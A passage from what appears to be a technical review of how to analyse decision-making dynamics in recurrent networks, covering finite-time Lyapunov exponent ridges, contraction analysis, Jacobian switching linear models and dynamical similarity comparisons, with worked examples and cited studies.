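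But neither line is the boundary for the answer at t = 1, which is at −0.18. Shortening the window to 1 unit does not help, because the FTLE then has a broad hump that falls only from 1.49 at its peak near −0.16 to 1.47 at −0.2. The exponent measures how much states separate, and that separation has no distinctive feature where x changes sign. Finding the boundary of the answer requires including the readout in the calculation.

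Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026), in *Dynamics to decision*, proved a similar result for classifiers, treating each layer as a time step. The simplest case has two equally common classes whose examples scatter around their means with the same spread in every direction. If the means are 2 apart and the spread is 1, the best classifier gives a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−2r)) at distance r from the boundary. The slope of this function is 0.5 at the boundary and 0.035 at a distance of 2, so the FTLE of the probability has a ridge at the boundary. The logit, the score that the classifier converts into the probability in the last step, equals 2r under the usual cross-entropy training. Its slope is 2 everywhere, so its FTLE has no ridge. Training the score with squared error instead restores the ridge without moving the boundary.

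Panahi and colleagues also show that, with three or more classes, expansion can be lowest at the decision boundary. For hidden states, a ridge marks the boundary only under further conditions on how the network separates the classes and how the readout uses them.

In experiments, ridges marked the decision boundary in some networks but not in others. *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* (2026) examined classifiers whose state follows a differential equation for a fixed time. The ridges coincided with the decision boundaries both in a network with a fixed rule and in one whose rule changed during the run. In *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks* (2023), narrow networks had clear ridges at the boundary, but the ridges disappeared as the networks became wider.

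A 200 by 200 grid of starting states on a plane requires 40,000 runs, and a full grid in 100 dimensions is impossible, so the choice of plane determines which boundaries are visible. Differences between runs can underestimate a sharp ridge. If two runs start 0.01 apart and end at attractors 2 apart, the estimated exponent over 10 time units is ln(200)/10, or 0.53, although the true value on the ridge is 1.05. Calculating M from Jacobians avoids this error, but a coarse grid can still miss the ridge's peak.

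### Convergence without a fixed point

Contraction analysis asks the opposite question, namely whether all trajectories that receive the same input come together. The analyst does not need to know where they are going. For a network with discrete steps, it is enough to find one positive-definite matrix P and a number ρ below 1 such that

δᵀJᵀPJδ ≤ ρ²·δᵀPδ

for every displacement δ, at every state and input under consideration. P defines a way of measuring distance, and the condition says that each step shrinks this distance by at least the factor ρ. In continuous time, the corresponding theorem in *Neuronal networks and controlled symmetries, a generic framework* guarantees exponential convergence to a single trajectory, which may keep moving for as long as the input does.

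In non-normal networks, it matters how distance is measured. In the first example of amplification, with dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 10x₂ and dx₂/dt = −x₂, the ordinary distance between two trajectories can grow at first. If displacements in x₂ count ten times as much as those in x₁, the distance between any two trajectories shrinks at a rate of at least 0.5. *Contracting Implicit Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) uses a similar reweighting to prove that a small network contracts. Finding a suitable P for a large network is harder, and a network may contract even if the search for P fails.

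Contraction puts an upper bound on how much an early push can still affect a later readout. Different starts can give different answers at the readout, as (0, 1) and (0, −1) did at t = 1 in that example. An answer can also change later. The system dx/dt = −x + u contracts everywhere, but a later input can always reverse the sign of x.

A network with two attractors cannot contract as a whole, since states in different basins stay apart. *Beyond exploding and vanishing gradients* (2019) excludes limit cycles and chaotic attractors for the same reason. The analysis can still apply to part of the state space. Suppose the double well receives an input that fluctuates between −0.3 and 0.3. At x = 0.7 the velocity is positive for every such input, so a state that has passed 0.7 cannot fall back below it. Beyond that point the Jacobian, 1 − 3x², is below −0.47, so any two states there halve their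 separation at least every 1.5 time units. The answer therefore stays positive, although the fluctuating input leaves no fixed point to settle at. The threshold of 0.7 is conservative, because these inputs can no longer reverse the answer once x exceeds 0.34.

Engineers can also build contraction into a network from the start. *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning* (2021) describes recurrent networks whose weights are restricted to values that guarantee it. Contraction is useful when the starting state is unknown and only the response to the input matters, but a contracting network cannot store a decision by settling into one of two attractors.

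### Switching between linear models

Jacobians along a path describe a nonlinear network as a different linear system at every step, which is accurate nearby but hard to interpret. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, looked for a simpler description. They trained a recurrent network F together with a second network E, which takes the current state a(t−1) and returns a reference point e(t). With the input term left out, the linear model moves the state according to

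a(t) − e(t) = J(e(t))·(a(t−1) − e(t)),

where J is the Jacobian of F. Training has four goals: F must solve the task, the linear model must solve it too, their states must agree, and each e(t) must be nearly a fixed point of F.

The standard approach linearises around the nearest fixed point, and its errors build up so quickly that Smith and colleagues could use it only to predict one step ahead. Their switching model ran through whole trials of the three-line memory task and the context task with a smaller error. It also assigns a reference point to every state, so the analyst does not have to guess which one applies.

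The method requires training an additional network and, more seriously, changes the network under study. On the memory task, the joint training changed the fixed points, even when it started from the weights of a network that had already learned the task. An explanation of the retrained network may therefore not apply to the original. On the context task, the fixed points stayed much the same.

Smith and colleagues also fitted the model to 2,296 reaches by a monkey, using data from 202 neurons. The model could have switched between many linear systems, but it used the same one at every time step of every trial. That rules out a separate attractor for each of the 108 kinds of reach, so in this model the differences between reaches must come from the starting state and the transient. The method still relies on reference points that are nearly at rest, and it should work badly where the trajectory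 stays far from all of them.

### Comparing whole flows

Similar trajectories are not enough to establish that two networks decide in the same way. For example, a unit that keeps 90 per cent of its activity at each step and receives an input of 0.1 can stay at 1 indefinitely, and so can one that keeps half and receives 0.5. *Comparing noisy neural population dynamics using optimal transport distances* (2024) constructs three systems, one with two attractors, one with a line attractor and one with a single point attractor, then chooses their inputs so that the average trajectories and the noise correlations are identical.

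Dynamical Similarity Analysis, which Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues, in *Beyond Geometry*, introduced, compares the rules that generate trajectories instead of their shapes. It does not take inputs into account, so it can classify two similar networks as different merely because they received different inputs. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2025), in *InputDSA*, extended it to separate the two influences. In the version that *Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA* (2026) uses, the fitted model is

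V(t+1) = A·V(t) + B·s(t),

where V is the network's state and s its input. The analysis then compares the matrices that describe how an input spreads through the state over successive steps, and splits the difference between two networks into a part due to A and a part due to B.

Separating a network's own dynamics from the effects of its inputs requires knowing the inputs. *BRAID* (2025) warns that a model fitted without them can mistake the dynamics of the input for those of the network. The same problem limits what the rat recordings can establish about autonomous flow. Even a measured input can be ambiguous. In the echo state study, the input s includes the previous action, which can depend on the network's state, so part of a feedback loop may be counted as input.

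A single linear model also has trouble with several basins, and Dabholkar and Barak note that comparisons of this kind do not always distinguish between them. When the equations are known, *Comparing Dynamical Models Through Diffeomorphic Vector Field Alignment* (2025) instead aligns the velocities directly, without simulating any trajectories. This makes the comparison more like a map of the whole state space and less tied to the states that the networks visit in a trial.

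### From one trial to the next

The separatrix of the double well can be used to predict the eventual outcome from any start and after any sudden push, provided the input is zero afterwards. But the commitment time of 0.605 in the example applies only to one start, one pulse and one readout time, and would have to be recalculated if the pulse came 0.2 units earlier. A set of tested trials can also miss rare cases. If none of 300 randomly chosen trials reverses under a given disturbance, the true share of reversals could still be as high as 1 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. The network may also respond differently to kinds of input that were not tested.

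It is possible to recover some generality by mapping the answer instead of the basins. Let ψ(x, t) now be the score that the readout will give if the state is x at time t and the input continues as planned. This value stays the same along a trajectory, so

∂ψ/∂t + ∇ψ·f(x, u(t)) = 0,

with ψ equal to the readout score at the deadline. The states where ψ is zero form the boundary between the two answers, and this boundary moves as the deadline approaches. In the example it passes through x = −0.18 at the start, for y = 0.2.

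A neural network could probably learn this function much as it learns a Koopman eigenfunction, with time as an extra variable. The learned function would cover every starting state, but only for one planned input and one readout. To cover many inputs, the network would also need a description of the input as a variable, which soon becomes impractical when the evidence changes at random on every step.
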